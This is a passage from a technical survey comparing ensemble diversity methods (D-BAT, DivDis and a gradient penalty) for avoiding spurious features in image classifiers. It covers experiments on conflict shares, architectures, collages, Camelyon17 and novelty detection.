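Benoit and colleagues tested how the unlabeled set affects both methods. They describe the set by its "spurious ratio", the share of inputs on which the unintended rule gives the correct label. The figures below are converted to the conflict share, which is one minus this ratio.

The researchers began with linear models in the square, using 500 labeled points, 5,000 unlabeled points and conflict shares of 100%, 75% and 50%. To compare the penalties without also comparing joint and sequential training, they built DivDis-Seq, which keeps the DivDis penalty but trains a second model against a fixed first one. Both methods started from the horizontal model.

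At a conflict share of 100%, D-BAT found the vertical boundary and DivDis-Seq found the diagonal. At 50%, DivDis-Seq found the vertical boundary, while D-BAT reversed the horizontal one and so mislabelled the source data. These results match the calculation and a proof in the same paper.

The proof assumes that both models are completely certain, so a single agreement makes D-BAT's penalty infinite. This implies that D-BAT stops fitting the source labels as soon as the unlabeled set covers any part of the source quarters, whatever the diversity weight. In the experiment, where predictions were less certain and there were finitely many points, D-BAT's boundary rotated gradually from vertical to reversed horizontal as the conflict share fell. With a small neural network in place of the linear model, D-BAT again mislabelled source points at conflict shares of 75% and 50%, while DivDis-Seq did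 not.

The original DivDis, with both heads trained together, found the horizontal and vertical boundaries at a conflict share of 50% but missed the vertical one at 100%. The formula for mutual information suggests why. At 50%, two boundaries that fit the source data can differ on half of the unlabeled points only if one is horizontal and the other vertical. At 100%, many pairs differ on half of the points, such as the horizontal and the diagonal, so the penalty does not require either head to be vertical.

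### Dominoes and celebrity photographs

Benoit and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network on the dominoes with digits and vehicles. They varied the share of unlabeled images that reversed the source pairing from 0% to 100% and reported the best member's accuracy on test images with unrelated halves.

D-BAT did best at a conflict share of 100%, and both versions of DivDis did best at 50%. At other conflict shares, their accuracy was as much as 30 percentage points lower. The pattern was similar on dominoes with clothes instead of vehicles. As the conflict share fell from 50% towards zero, the accuracy of all the methods approached the 50% expected from guessing.

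The two best values match the calculation's predictions. The decline below 50% needs a further explanation, because the correct rule still has the lowest penalty there among rules that fit the source labels. One likely cause is that the correct rule reduces the penalty less when conflict inputs are rare. If 1% of the unlabeled images are conflict inputs, replacing a copy of the digit rule with the vehicle rule lowers the mutual information only from 1 bit to 0.92 bits.

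The diversity weight, which Benoit and colleagues set to 5 for D-BAT and 50 for both versions of DivDis, could also have caused the losses. By the formula above, a weight of 5 gives a flexible D-BAT member an incentive to mislabel source-like images whenever the conflict share is below 80%, so a smaller weight should help. In their tests, however, larger weights generally gave better accuracy. Even with the best weight chosen separately for each conflict share, D-BAT still did best at 100% and DivDis at 50%. Adding more members did not make up for an unsuitable unlabeled set either.

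The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, where the models predicted hair colour, which was completely correlated with gender in the source data. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Conflict share | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6 ± 0.3 | 84.8 ± 0.2 |
| 50% | 82.8 ± 0.2 | 86.1 ± 0.1 |
| 0% | 74.6 ± 0.6 | 73.2 ± 0.4 |

Each method again did best at its predicted share of conflict inputs, but moving to the other method's best share lowered its accuracy by less than two points. D-BAT also had no advantage at 100%, where the calculation predicts one. Both methods lost 8 to 13 points when there were no conflict inputs, so having some mattered more than having the right share. These are average accuracies, however, and differences in the worst group could be larger.

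Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting unlabeled data with a suitable conflict share, or combining the two penalties according to an estimate of that share. If the true rule fits the source data, the conflict share between it and the first model's rule equals the first model's error rate on the unlabeled set. A developer could therefore estimate the share by correctly labeling a random sample of that set, and 100 labels would usually be enough to get within about 10 percentage points. Some later methods instead set the share by selecting or generating the inputs.

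### Members that disagree and are all no better than chance

Even with a suitable unlabeled set, disagreement does not guarantee that any member is useful. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for two classes and *N* new inputs, an ensemble can have 2*N* − 1 members that are all at most 50% accurate, even though any two agree on at most half of the inputs. The proof uses a Hadamard code, a set of binary strings in which any two differ in at least half the positions. Such codes exist, for example, when *N* is a power of two.

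With four new inputs, the code contains these eight strings, each of which represents one set of predictions:

$$1111,\;1100,\;1010,\;1001,\;0110,\;0101,\;0011,\;0000.$$

If 1100 is the correct labelling, each of the other seven matches it in either two positions or none. An ensemble with those seven sets of predictions would be very diverse, but no member would do better than guessing. Fitting the source labels does not rule out these members if the models are flexible enough to label the new inputs independently of the source data.

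A network's architecture and starting weights favour some rules over others. To measure this, Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks from different random starts on the labels that an ensemble member had produced, then checked how often the two agreed on further inputs. High agreement means that the architecture readily learns the member's rule. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with a planted shortcut, agreement was 0.82 for D-BAT's rules, 0.81 for DivDis's and 0.83 for the true labels. It was 0.63 when the labels outside the source data were random.

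The members had therefore learned regular rules, but not the intended one. Their accuracy was only 60.1% for D-BAT and 57.3% for DivDis, compared with 50% for guessing. A bias toward learnable rules helps only if the intended rule is among those the network tends to learn.

### Architecture and pretraining

Pretraining can change which rules a network tends to learn. On Waterbirds, Benoit and colleagues compared a network trained from random weights with the same network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pretraining raised worst-group accuracy from 25.3% to 59.1% with D-BAT and from 28.9% to 81.3% with DivDis. The agreement measure stayed high in all four cases, so pretraining seems to have changed which of the learnable rules the members ended up with.

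They then tried ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds-CC. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for five of them. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. MoCo-v2 and MAE are pretraining methods that do not use labels.

| Architecture | Pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
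|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |

Both methods did best with the ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels, which both original papers also used. The second-best combination, which differed between the methods, scored 10.5 points lower with D-BAT and 21.1 points lower with DivDis. With the transformer pretrained on ImageNet labels, D-BAT scored 24 points higher than ordinary training, while DivDis scored 10 points lower.

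The conflict share does not predict these differences. In the standard Waterbirds validation and test images, half of the birds of each kind appear over the other kind's usual background, so the conflict share is about 50%. The calculation favours DivDis at that share, but with the best network DivDis led D-BAT by only 2.8 points, within the reported variation. With either transformer in the table, D-BAT was well ahead. A developer who chose the penalty by conflict share alone could therefore do much worse than one who also tested several pretrained networks.

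The DivDis results are not directly comparable with the 82.4% that Lee's group reported for the same task. Benoit and colleagues used another version of the dataset and switched off the random image changes that DivDis normally applies during training, to make the comparison with D-BAT fairer.

On Office-Home, the transformer pretrained on ImageNet labels was the best network for both D-BAT, with 79.2% accuracy, and DivDis, with 70.7%. With ordinary training it reached 75.9%. The ResNet-50 pretrained on the same labels reached only 58.3% with ordinary training, and neither penalty improved on that. The choice of network therefore mattered much more than the choice of penalty. A network's accuracy on ImageNet also poorly predicted how well it would do with either method, because the most accurate one, the transformer pretrained with MAE, was not the best for either method on either dataset.

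As with DivDis, adding members did not close the gap between networks. Benoit and colleagues extended D-BAT to five members on Waterbirds-CC, using D-BAT's second-best network. The second member reached 57.1%, and each later one reached about 45%.

### The same unlabeled set with two architectures

The conflict share also depends on which rule the first model learns, so the same unlabeled set can have different conflict shares for different architectures. Benoit and colleagues showed this by using D-BAT with a fully connected network and a convolutional ResNet-18. They split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and used the group as the true label. For each architecture, they found an unintended rule that it learned more readily than the true one. Both unintended rules gave the correct label on all of the roughly 12,000 source images, so with ordinary training each network learned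 its own unintended rule.

The researchers then made two unlabeled sets of about 24,000 images each. In one, the fully connected network's preferred rule was always wrong and the ResNet's was right half the time. In the other, the reverse was true. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out images from the same distribution as the corresponding unlabeled set.

| Rule that is always wrong on the unlabeled set | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
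|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's | 89.2 ± 0.8 | 56.7 ± 0.8 |
| The ResNet's | 55.4 ± 0.3 | 77.0 ± 0.7 |

D-BAT succeeded when the conflict share for the first model's own rule was 100% and performed close to chance when it was 50%, matching the calculation. Which architecture performed better also changed as the researchers gradually turned one unlabeled set into the other.

A second pair of architectures gave a less clear result. When a vision transformer replaced the fully connected network, the ResNet reached 79.0% on its favourable set and 58.1% on the other. The transformer reached 76.4% and 68.1%, so it stayed well above chance even at a conflict share of 50%. Benoit and colleagues expect DivDis to depend on the architecture in a similar way, but they did not test this because DivDis trains its models jointly, which makes a targeted experiment hard to design.

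## The three penalties tested on the same images

The experiments on conflict shares compared DivDis with D-BAT but left out the gradient penalty. Direct tests of the gradient penalty against the other two come from the DivDis and D-BAT papers. In each paper, the proposed method used unlabeled images that the gradient penalty did not. The most detailed test uses collages, the four-block images of Teney and colleagues.

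### Four images in a grid

The collages extend the two-part images of Shah and colleagues to a two-by-two grid. One block shows a digit 0 or 1, another a house number 0 or 1, another a pullover or a coat, and the last a car or a truck. In the 51,200 training collages, every block matches the label. The four test sets have 10,240 collages each, and only one block is informative in each set.

Teney and colleagues converted the collages to greyscale and shrank them to 16 × 16 pixels, so each block was 8 × 8. The ensemble members were small fully connected networks that took the pixels directly as input. Because each block always occupies the same position, members that rely on different blocks have exactly orthogonal gradients. This fixed layout suits a gradient penalty unusually well, since in ordinary photographs the same pixel may show the animal in one image and the background in the next.

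The table gives the accuracy of the best member on each test set, in per cent.

| Members | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, no penalty | 99.7 ± 0.0 | 50.0 ± 0.1 | 51.2 ± 0.3 | 50.1 ± 0.1 |
| 8 with penalty | 97.3 ± 0.5 | 82.1 ± 6.0 | 59.6 ± 4.0 | 55.8 ± 1.9 |
| 16 with penalty | 96.6 ± 1.2 | 72.1 ± 10.3 | 64.6 ± 4.0 | 58.4 ± 1.4 |
| 32 with penalty | 95.6 ± 0.3 | 81.8 ± 5.3 | 69.2 ± 2.8 | 61.1 ± 1.0 |
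| 64 with penalty | 95.5 ± 0.1 | 80.9 ± 5.8 | 70.7 ± 1.5 | 60.8 ± 0.9 |
| 96 with penalty | 95.8 ± 0.8 | 84.7 ± 4.0 | 71.7 ± 1.1 | 61.7 ± 1.2 |
| Trained with only this block informative | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

Choosing the best member by test accuracy does not explain these gains, because the best of 96 independent guessers would reach only about 51.2% on a test set of this size. The members also specialised. In a collection of 32, the best member on house numbers scored 79.3% there but only 51.0% on digits and 51.4% on vehicles. The separation was imperfect, because the best member on vehicles also scored 56.1% on clothing.

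A larger collection helps mainly with the harder blocks, but it also makes selection harder. Lee and colleagues derive the number of random labels that suffices to identify the best of *N* members with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$m=\frac{2\,(\ln 2N-\ln\delta)}{\Delta^2},$$

where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best member and the second best. With a gap of 20 percentage points and δ = 0.05, this gives 254 labels for four members and 413 for 96. The size of the collection therefore matters less than the gap. In a large collection, several members may use the same block and have similar error rates, but choosing the second best of them then costs little accuracy.

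### Four heads against sixteen networks

In 2022, Teney and colleagues predicted that DivDis and D-BAT would do poorly on the collages, which contain four features, because each method had trained only two models. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis with four heads and compared it with the published results for the gradient penalty. They also wrote their own implementation of the gradient penalty and thank Teney for help reproducing the collage experiments. The table shows both sets of results, again for the best member on each block.

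| Method | Members | Pixels a side | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, published | 16 | 16 | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| Gradient penalty, rerun | 8 | 16 | 99.5 | 70.0 | 56.3 | 50.9 |
| Gradient penalty, rerun | 16 | 16 | 99.7 | 86.3 | 65.9 | 60.8 |
| Gradient penalty, shared layers | 16 | 16 | 99.7 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| Gradient penalty, rerun | 16 | 32 | 99.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
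| DivDis | 2 | 16 | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis | 4 | 16 | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| DivDis | 4 | 32 | 96.5 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that DivDis with four heads is competitive with up to 16 gradient-diversified networks. That conclusion depends on the published result for 16 networks, which varied by 10.3 points on house numbers and was worse there than the result for eight. Teney and colleagues attribute the dip to noise. In the rerun, the 16 networks averaged 78.2% over the four blocks, against 73.5% for DivDis. They beat DivDis on three blocks, including vehicles, where DivDis was barely better than guessing, and trailed it by 0.2 points on clothing.

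DivDis had 3,496 parameters, while the 16 separate networks had 54,304. But it also had the right number of heads for the four features. Lee and colleagues call having the right number crucial, and a developer would not normally know it.

Two heads scored above chance on three blocks, which suggests that a head with accuracy above 50% on a block has not always learned that block alone. One head may have combined several blocks. Suppose the second head follows the house number when the vehicle is a car and the clothing when it is a truck. This rule fits every source label and is independent of the digit rule on images with random blocks, so it brings the mutual information to zero. But it matches the house number on only 75% of those images, and the clothing on 75%. Averaging runs in which the second head learned different blocks could produce the same pattern.

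The unlabeled set was close to ideal for DivDis. Lee and colleagues built it from collages whose four blocks vary independently. Any two single-block rules then differ on half of the images, so four heads that each use a different block have no mutual information. The gradient penalty used only the source collages, in which the four blocks always match.

The same unlabeled set would suit D-BAT less well. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on the collages, but its ideal second member can be calculated. The four blocks have 16 combinations of classes, and the source data contain two of them. If the first member uses the digit, the second minimises the penalty by predicting the opposite of the digit's class on the 14 combinations missing from the source data. It then matches each of the remaining blocks on 10 of the 16 combinations, or 62.5%. D-BAT's best-member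 scores would look like partial success on three blocks, although the second member had learned none of them as a separate rule.

### Shared layers

When 16 members shared all layers but the last, the gradient penalty left accuracy at chance on every block except the digits. Doubling the members to 32 did not help. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that DivDis scales better, because it can add heads with almost no overhead.

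The result shows a limitation for developers who lack the resources to train separate networks. It is weaker evidence about the penalty itself, because Teney and colleagues advise against using it with shared trainable layers.

### Images with more pixels

Doubling the side length of the collages raised the number of input dimensions from 256 to 1,024. At the larger size, ensembles trained with the gradient penalty learned only the digits, while the results for DivDis changed little. Lee and colleagues suggest that the number of input dimensions affects methods that compare members in input space but not methods that compare their outputs.

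There is a theoretical reason to expect some sensitivity to block size. Teney and colleagues note that the number of models with mutually orthogonal gradients grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and that many of those models make the same predictions on natural images. A larger digit block contains more neighbouring pixels with similar values, so members have more ways to separate their gradients while still relying on the same digit. The clearest heat maps in the 2021 paper are consistent with this, since they come from a model trained on collages four pixels a side, with four pixels in each block.

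However, the number of inputs cannot be the whole explanation, and how many of them are near-copies of one another probably matters more. Even the small digit block has 64 pixels, enough for 16 mutually orthogonal gradients, yet the members still found the other blocks. On PACS, the pretrained network supplied 512 features, twice as many inputs as the small collages, and the penalty still produced a member that transferred better to new images.

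The diversity weight may also have contributed. Suppose each pixel becomes four identical pixels, and an ensemble member spreads the weight it gave the original pixel evenly over them. Each gradient entry is then a quarter as large. The dot product of two such gradients has four times as many terms, each one sixteenth as large, so the penalty for using the same rule falls to a quarter. The diversity weight would have to be about four times as large to compensate. Lee and colleagues do not list the collages in their table of settings, so it is unclear whether they adjusted the weight. A test with several weights at each image size, and with the 2022 penalty on unrealistic directions, would separate these explanations.

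The larger collages do not show that comparing outputs is unaffected by dimension either, because the number of outputs stayed at two. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Yunis tested negative correlation learning, which rewards ensemble members for making different predictions, on language models. These ensembles did not differ significantly from random ones on data outside the training distribution. Yunis suspects that such a large output distribution lets members differ in pathological ways, and so also tried a version limited to the top entry of the distribution.

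### Paired digits with two heads

Pagliardini and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on domino images with a 0 or 1 on top and a 7 or 9 below. In the source data, either digit determines the label. They trained two heads together, either directly on the pixels or on top of a shared two-layer convolutional network, and repeated each version with five seeds. They measured accuracy on ordinary pairs and on pairs with a random top digit, where only a head that uses the bottom digit can do well.

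Pagliardini and colleagues report two settings of the gradient penalty. With the setting that gave the best compromise between the two scores, the heads lost accuracy on ordinary pairs and still did not learn either digit well. With the setting that kept accuracy on ordinary pairs close to 100%, accuracy on random pairs rose only slightly. D-BAT's second model scored highly on both. They attribute the difference to gradients that are orthogonal but carry the same information.

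They also acknowledge that the gradient penalty might need more heads. The collage results support this, since the vehicle score in the rerun rose from 50.9% with eight members to 60.8% with 16. A test with only two heads is therefore severe, but the difference matters in practice, because D-BAT found two features with two members and nobody has shown that the gradient penalty can reliably find as many features as it has members. The failure also occurred in the version that used pixels directly, so a shared trainable encoder can't be the only cause.

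In this test, D-BAT's unlabeled images paired the two digits at random. Pagliardini and colleagues also trained D-BAT with unlabeled images whose bottom digits came from classes outside the source and target tasks, and they report that accuracy on random pairs still improved by 28%. On this dataset, D-BAT does not need unlabeled images of the target classes, but it does need images in which the top digit varies separately from the rest of the image.

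### Waterbirds under complete correlation

Lee and colleagues also tested a two-member ensemble trained with the gradient penalty on Waterbirds-CC. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.4 ± 1.6%, compared with 34.8% for the plain ensemble and 82.4% for DivDis. The gradient penalty gave no measurable benefit, and the 49-point gap to DivDis is far too large to be noise.

The cause of the gap is less certain. DivDis trained on unlabeled images that included waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the two groups missing from the source data. It also used 16 labels to choose between its heads. This selection step barely helped the plain ensemble, but there is no comparable result for the ensemble trained with the gradient penalty. If one of that ensemble's two members had learned to recognise the birds, averaging the two could have hidden it. The ensemble was also far smaller than the one Teney and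 colleagues used on photographs, which had 64 members.

Small differences between the baselines deserve little weight. Elsewhere in the same paper, a single model trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds-CC has a worst-group accuracy of 7.0%, nearly 28 points below the plain ensemble. Combining two randomly initialised copies of a network that uses the background should not improve accuracy that much, so the training settings probably differed too.

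Lee and colleagues tested whether a few labels from the target distribution could explain DivDis's success. They gave other methods between 4 and 128 labeled target images, either as extra training data or to retrain the last layer of a finished network. In their tests under complete correlation, DivDis with four labels outperformed both alternatives with 128. The labels alone probably don't explain its success, but neither alternative used the unlabeled images.

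### What the unlabeled images contribute

A developer who already has suitable unlabeled images can reasonably test each method with the data it was designed to use. But these tests do not show that comparing outputs is better than comparing gradients, because the unlabeled set contained the combinations that distinguish the rules.

Comparing DivDis with other methods that use unlabeled data helps separate the effect of the data from the effect of the penalty. On the pneumothorax X-rays, Lee and colleagues also tried pseudo-labelling, which trains a network on its own predictions for unlabeled images. Pseudo-labelling raised the area under the ROC curve for patients without a drain by only 0.004, compared with 0.020 for DivDis. On the tissue images of Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, while five other methods that used unlabeled data ranged from 67.7% to 86.7%. Unlabeled images alone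 therefore don't explain the gains, at least on these two datasets. None of the comparison methods used a gradient penalty.

The ranking on Camelyon17 also depends on whether methods are compared by final accuracy or by gain over their own baselines. Lee and colleagues contrast DivDis's 90.4% accuracy with the 82.5% that Teney and colleagues reported in 2022 for their gradient method. That method was built on a frozen network, for which ordinary training reached 68.4%, so the gain was 14.1 points. With unlabeled images from the validation hospital, the same source that DivDis used, D-BAT reached 88.8%, a gain of 8.5 points over its baseline of 80.3%. D-BAT therefore had higher final accuracy than the gradient method but a smaller gain. When D-BAT's unlabeled images came from the test hospital instead, its accuracy rose to 93.1%. That 4.3-point increase is larger than the 1.6-point difference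 between D-BAT and DivDis when both used images from the validation hospital.

The gradient penalty and DivDis had the most similar information in the collage tests. The 2022 version of the gradient penalty learned realistic directions from collages that included every combination of blocks, and it reached an average best score of 76.2% with eight members. DivDis reached 73.5% with four heads and a similar unlabeled set. The 2.7-point difference does not establish which penalty is better, because the numbers of members, the implementations and the amount of tuning also differed. The result does suggest that much of the gradient penalty's apparent weakness comes from missing information about how the blocks can vary.

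Independent researchers have compared only some of the methods. Benoit and colleagues left out the gradient penalty, and Yunis compared other diversity losses with random ensembles. A decisive comparison would test all three penalties with the same unlabeled images, number of separate networks and amount of tuning.

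## Members that disagree by being wrong

DivDis and D-BAT compare members' predictions on the unlabeled set without using the correct labels, so a member can lower its penalty by getting those inputs wrong. The minimum rate of these errors can be found by counting.

### A limit on accuracy

Suppose two members give different labels to a share *r* of the unlabeled inputs. At most one of them can be right on each of those inputs, so their error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ satisfy

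$$e_1+e_2\ge r.$$

The following limits are an elementary derivation, not a published result. If all members give different labels to every input, at most one can be right each time, so their accuracies add up to at most 100%. With two members and two classes, the accuracies add up to exactly 100%, because one member must be right whenever the other is wrong. If the first model is 93% accurate, the second is therefore 7% accurate. If five members all give different labels to every input in a ten-class task, their average accuracy is at most 20%.

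The mutual-information penalty of DivDis has a less extreme optimum. With two equally common classes, it reaches zero when the members differ on half of the inputs. If the first member is 93% accurate, the second is then between 43% and 57% accurate, which is close to guessing.

A perfect second model can therefore satisfy D-BAT's penalty completely only if the first model is wrong on every unlabeled input. Otherwise, a good second model must incur some penalty. The bound can also be used to detect high error rates without labels. If two members disagree on 80% of the unlabeled set, at least one of them is wrong on at least 40% of it.

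### Reversing a rule on recognised inputs

A second member can make its errors systematically. It can learn to tell unlabeled inputs from source inputs, then follow the first model's rule on source inputs and reverse it on unlabeled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues list the underlying weakness as a limitation of D-BAT, but they do not state this rule explicitly.

Suppose a photographer took all the source pictures of cows and camels without a flash and all the unlabeled ones with a flash. The first model uses the background. The table compares it with two possible second models.

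| Photograph | Flash | Background rule | Animal rule | Background rule, reversed with flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (source) | No | Cow | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand (source) | No | Camel | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow | Cow | Camel |
| Cow on sand | Yes | Camel | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on grass | Yes | Cow | Camel | Camel |
| Camel on sand | Yes | Camel | Camel | Cow |

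The animal rule disagrees with the first model on two of the four unlabeled photographs, and the reversed rule disagrees with it on all four. If every member gives its predicted label a probability of 99%, the average D-BAT penalty is 1.97 for the animal rule and 0.02 for the reversed rule. Training therefore favours the reversed rule, even though it is right on only half of the unlabeled photographs and captures nothing about animals.

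Accuracy on source data cannot reveal the problem, because no source photograph has a flash and the reversed rule and the background rule therefore make identical predictions on all of them, including those held out from training. A heat map for a source photograph would show both models using the background. Labeling a few of the unlabeled photographs would expose the reversed rule, especially if the first model is accurate on them. If the background rule is right on 93% of a set, the reversed rule is right on 7%.

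Penalizing mutual information avoids the reversed rule in this example, because two opposite sets of predictions share a full bit of information. The penalty fails if only half of the unlabeled photographs have a flash and the flash is unrelated to the background and the animal. The reversed rule then differs from the background rule on exactly half of the unlabeled set, and their mutual information is zero, as it is for the animal rule and the background rule. The reversed rule also predicts each label equally often, so the label-balance term does not exclude it.

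### Capacity and unfamiliar images

The reversed rule has to combine two features, because what the background means depends on the flash. A network with a hidden layer can reverse the background rule on all four flash photographs and still fit the source labels, but a linear classifier that receives the background, the animal and the flash as three numbers cannot. This is a simple example of why larger networks need a weaker D-BAT penalty.

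The rule must also recognise the unlabelled images. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, give a rough measure of how easy this is. They trained a classifier to separate labelled source images from an unlabelled set in which half the images belonged to new classes, then tested how well it picked out the new classes. The area under the ROC curve was 1.00 when the source images were CIFAR-10 photographs and the new images were house numbers. It was 0.85 when both came from CIFAR-10 but showed different objects, and 0.66 for a similar split of CIFAR-100.

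A network that can tell which images are unlabeled does not always reverse its rule on them. D-BAT succeeded when the unlabeled images were unfamiliar coloured digits, but gained little when they were dominoes with frogs and cats.

Giving less weight to unlabeled inputs that resemble source data, as Mishra and Liu do when estimating error, concentrates the penalty on the inputs that are easiest to recognise as new. It can reduce errors only on familiar inputs, and it does not prevent this kind of reversal.

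### Tissue images from another hospital

On Camelyon17, the first model is fairly accurate and the unlabeled images are easy to recognise. Images from the test hospital have visibly higher contrast than the source images, so a network could use contrast in the same way as the flash.

The table shows percent accuracy on images from the test hospital. DivDis and one version of D-BAT used unlabeled images from another hospital, which also supplied the labeled validation images.

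| Training | Unlabeled images | Single model | Two models averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 80.3 ± 0.4 | 80.9 ± 1.5 |
| D-BAT | Validation hospital | 88.8 ± 1.4 | 85.9 ± 0.9 |
| D-BAT | Test hospital | 93.1 ± 0.3 | 91.9 ± 0.4 |
| DivDis | Validation hospital | 90.4 ± 1.8 | |

When DivDis and D-BAT use the same unlabeled images, the difference between their results is within the reported variation. The comparison is also imperfect because Lee and colleagues normally use labels from the target data to select a head, while Pagliardini and colleagues use labels from the validation hospital to select a model.

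The D-BAT result shows that the second model did not simply reverse the first model's predictions. If the first model was about as accurate as an ordinarily trained one, it was wrong on 19.7% of the test images. The second was wrong on 6.9%, so the two disagreed on between 12.8% and 26.6% of the images. Where they disagreed, the second model was right at least 74% of the time. A model that reversed every prediction would have disagreed with the first on all the images and been right on only 19.7% of them.

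The second model must then have agreed with the first on at least 73% of the test images, despite a penalty for each agreement. This was possible because Pagliardini and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only one millionth.

### How the weight was chosen

Pagliardini and colleagues tried six weights on Camelyon17, from 0.1 down to 0.000001 by factors of ten. The smallest worked best, so an even smaller one might have worked better. On the other two natural datasets, the best weights were inside the range they tried, at 0.0001 for Waterbirds and 0.00001 for Office-Home. They used 0.2 for the test of confidence on unfamiliar images.

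The paper gives two reasons for using a small weight on the disagreement term: a large network and an unlabeled set that resembles the source data. It cites Camelyon17 as an example of both.

Their selection rule probably favoured small weights as well. For each setting, they trained two members and kept the setting with the highest average validation accuracy across both. By the bound above, this average is at most 1 − *r*/2 if the members differ on a share *r* of the validation images. When the unlabeled and validation images come from the same hospital, a weight large enough to make the members disagree on every image gives an average of exactly 50%, whatever the members have learned. The rule therefore rejects strong disagreement on this dataset, which protects against reversal, but it would also reject a pair with one perfect model and one that was always wrong.

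### Whether so small a penalty can explain the gain

A rough calculation using the size of the training set shows how weak the penalty was. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) gives that size as 302,436 images. For one labelled image, the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the difference between a network's two class scores has a size of at most 1, which it approaches when the network is confidently wrong. For one unlabelled image, the corresponding gradient of D-BAT's penalty also has a size of at most 1, before multiplication by the weight.

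Pagliardini and colleagues trained for 60 epochs, or passes through the training data, so the source loss came from about 18 million presentations of labelled images. If each step used as many unlabelled images as labelled ones, the network also processed about 18 million unlabelled images. Their combined gradient, after being multiplied by one millionth, is at most that of about 18 labelled images that the network gets completely wrong, each seen once.

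This comparison somewhat understates the penalty's strength. Gradients from the source images partly cancel and become small once the network fits those images, while the penalty keeps pushing in the same direction as long as the models agree. A weak but steady push could decide between two rules that fit the source data equally well. It is still surprising that such a small push removes nearly two thirds of the errors.

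Another possible cause is simply that the network processed the unlabeled images. The model was a ResNet-50, whose batch normalisation layers rescale internal signals using averages from each batch of images. The layers also store running averages for later use. If the training program updated these running averages on unlabeled images too, the network would have adapted to the contrast of the new hospital's images even without a penalty. This would also fit the better result with images from the test hospital.

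The evidence does not settle how much of the effect comes from the penalty and how much from exposure to unlabeled images. Other methods that train on unlabeled Camelyon17 images scored as low as 67.7%, so exposure does not guarantee a gain. The six weights did not include zero. Training a second model with a weight of zero, while still passing the unlabeled images through it, would separate the two effects. The same test would be useful for DivDis, whose table of settings does not list a diversity weight for Camelyon17.

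### Wrong labels as a detector of new classes

Members that are wrong on unfamiliar inputs are useful for some purposes. Țifrea and colleagues consider a hospital whose classifier sorts X-rays into a fixed list of conditions. At the end of each week, the hospital wants to find images of new diseases in that week's unlabeled batch, which also contains many images of known conditions.

The method starts from a network trained on the known classes and makes several copies, usually three. For each copy, it assigns a different arbitrary label to the whole unlabeled batch. One copy might learn that every unlabeled X-ray shows pneumonia, and another that every one shows a healthy lung. Each copy also keeps training on the correctly labeled source data. The method then flags an image as new if the copies' output probabilities differ strongly.

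If training continued for long enough, the copies would also learn the arbitrary labels for known conditions and would disagree on everything. Țifrea and colleagues prevent this by stopping each copy early, when its accuracy on held-out source images is highest. This works because an unlabeled image of a known condition resembles many source images with the correct label, so the network is slow to learn a wrong label for it. An image of a new disease has no such neighbors, so the network learns its arbitrary label sooner.

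A suitable stopping time provably exists for a two-layer network under strong assumptions. The data must form clusters of similar size, each cluster must contain only one true class, and only a limited fraction of the labels in a cluster may be wrong. At the stopping time, the network fits the source data and the arbitrary labels on new classes but does not fit the wrong labels on known classes.

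The learning curves on real images had the same pattern. With house numbers 0 to 4 as known classes and 5 to 9 as new ones, the copies learned the arbitrary label on the new digits first, and held-out accuracy began to fall after seven epochs. With two halves of CIFAR-10, the new objects were more similar to the known ones, so training had to stop before the copies had learned the arbitrary label for all the new objects, which made detection less accurate.

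The table gives the area under the ROC curve for separating known classes from new ones.

| Known and new classes | Ordinary ensemble | Source-versus-unlabeled classifier | Ensemble with arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two halves of the house numbers | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Two halves of CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Two halves of CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

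When the new images look very different from the known ones, recognising them is enough and the ensemble adds nothing. The ensemble helps most when the classes are similar, but it still makes many mistakes. On the two halves of CIFAR-10, a threshold that catches 95% of the new images also flags 43% of the known ones, compared with 61% for an ordinary ensemble.

On a collection of medical tests, the method achieved an average area of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best competitor. That average includes easy cases, such as images from a completely different domain, and all the methods did much worse when only new diseases counted. Țifrea and colleagues also gave their method batches with equal numbers of new and known images, and measured its performance on those same batches.

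Early stopping is less useful for finding a second rule. Each copy gives its arbitrary label to a new image, so no copy has learned anything about what the image shows. Held-out source accuracy is also a poor stopping signal when a network can recognise every unlabeled image. In the flash example, the reversed rule classifies held-out source photographs perfectly, so accuracy on them would never fall.

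### How easily a model can be contradicted

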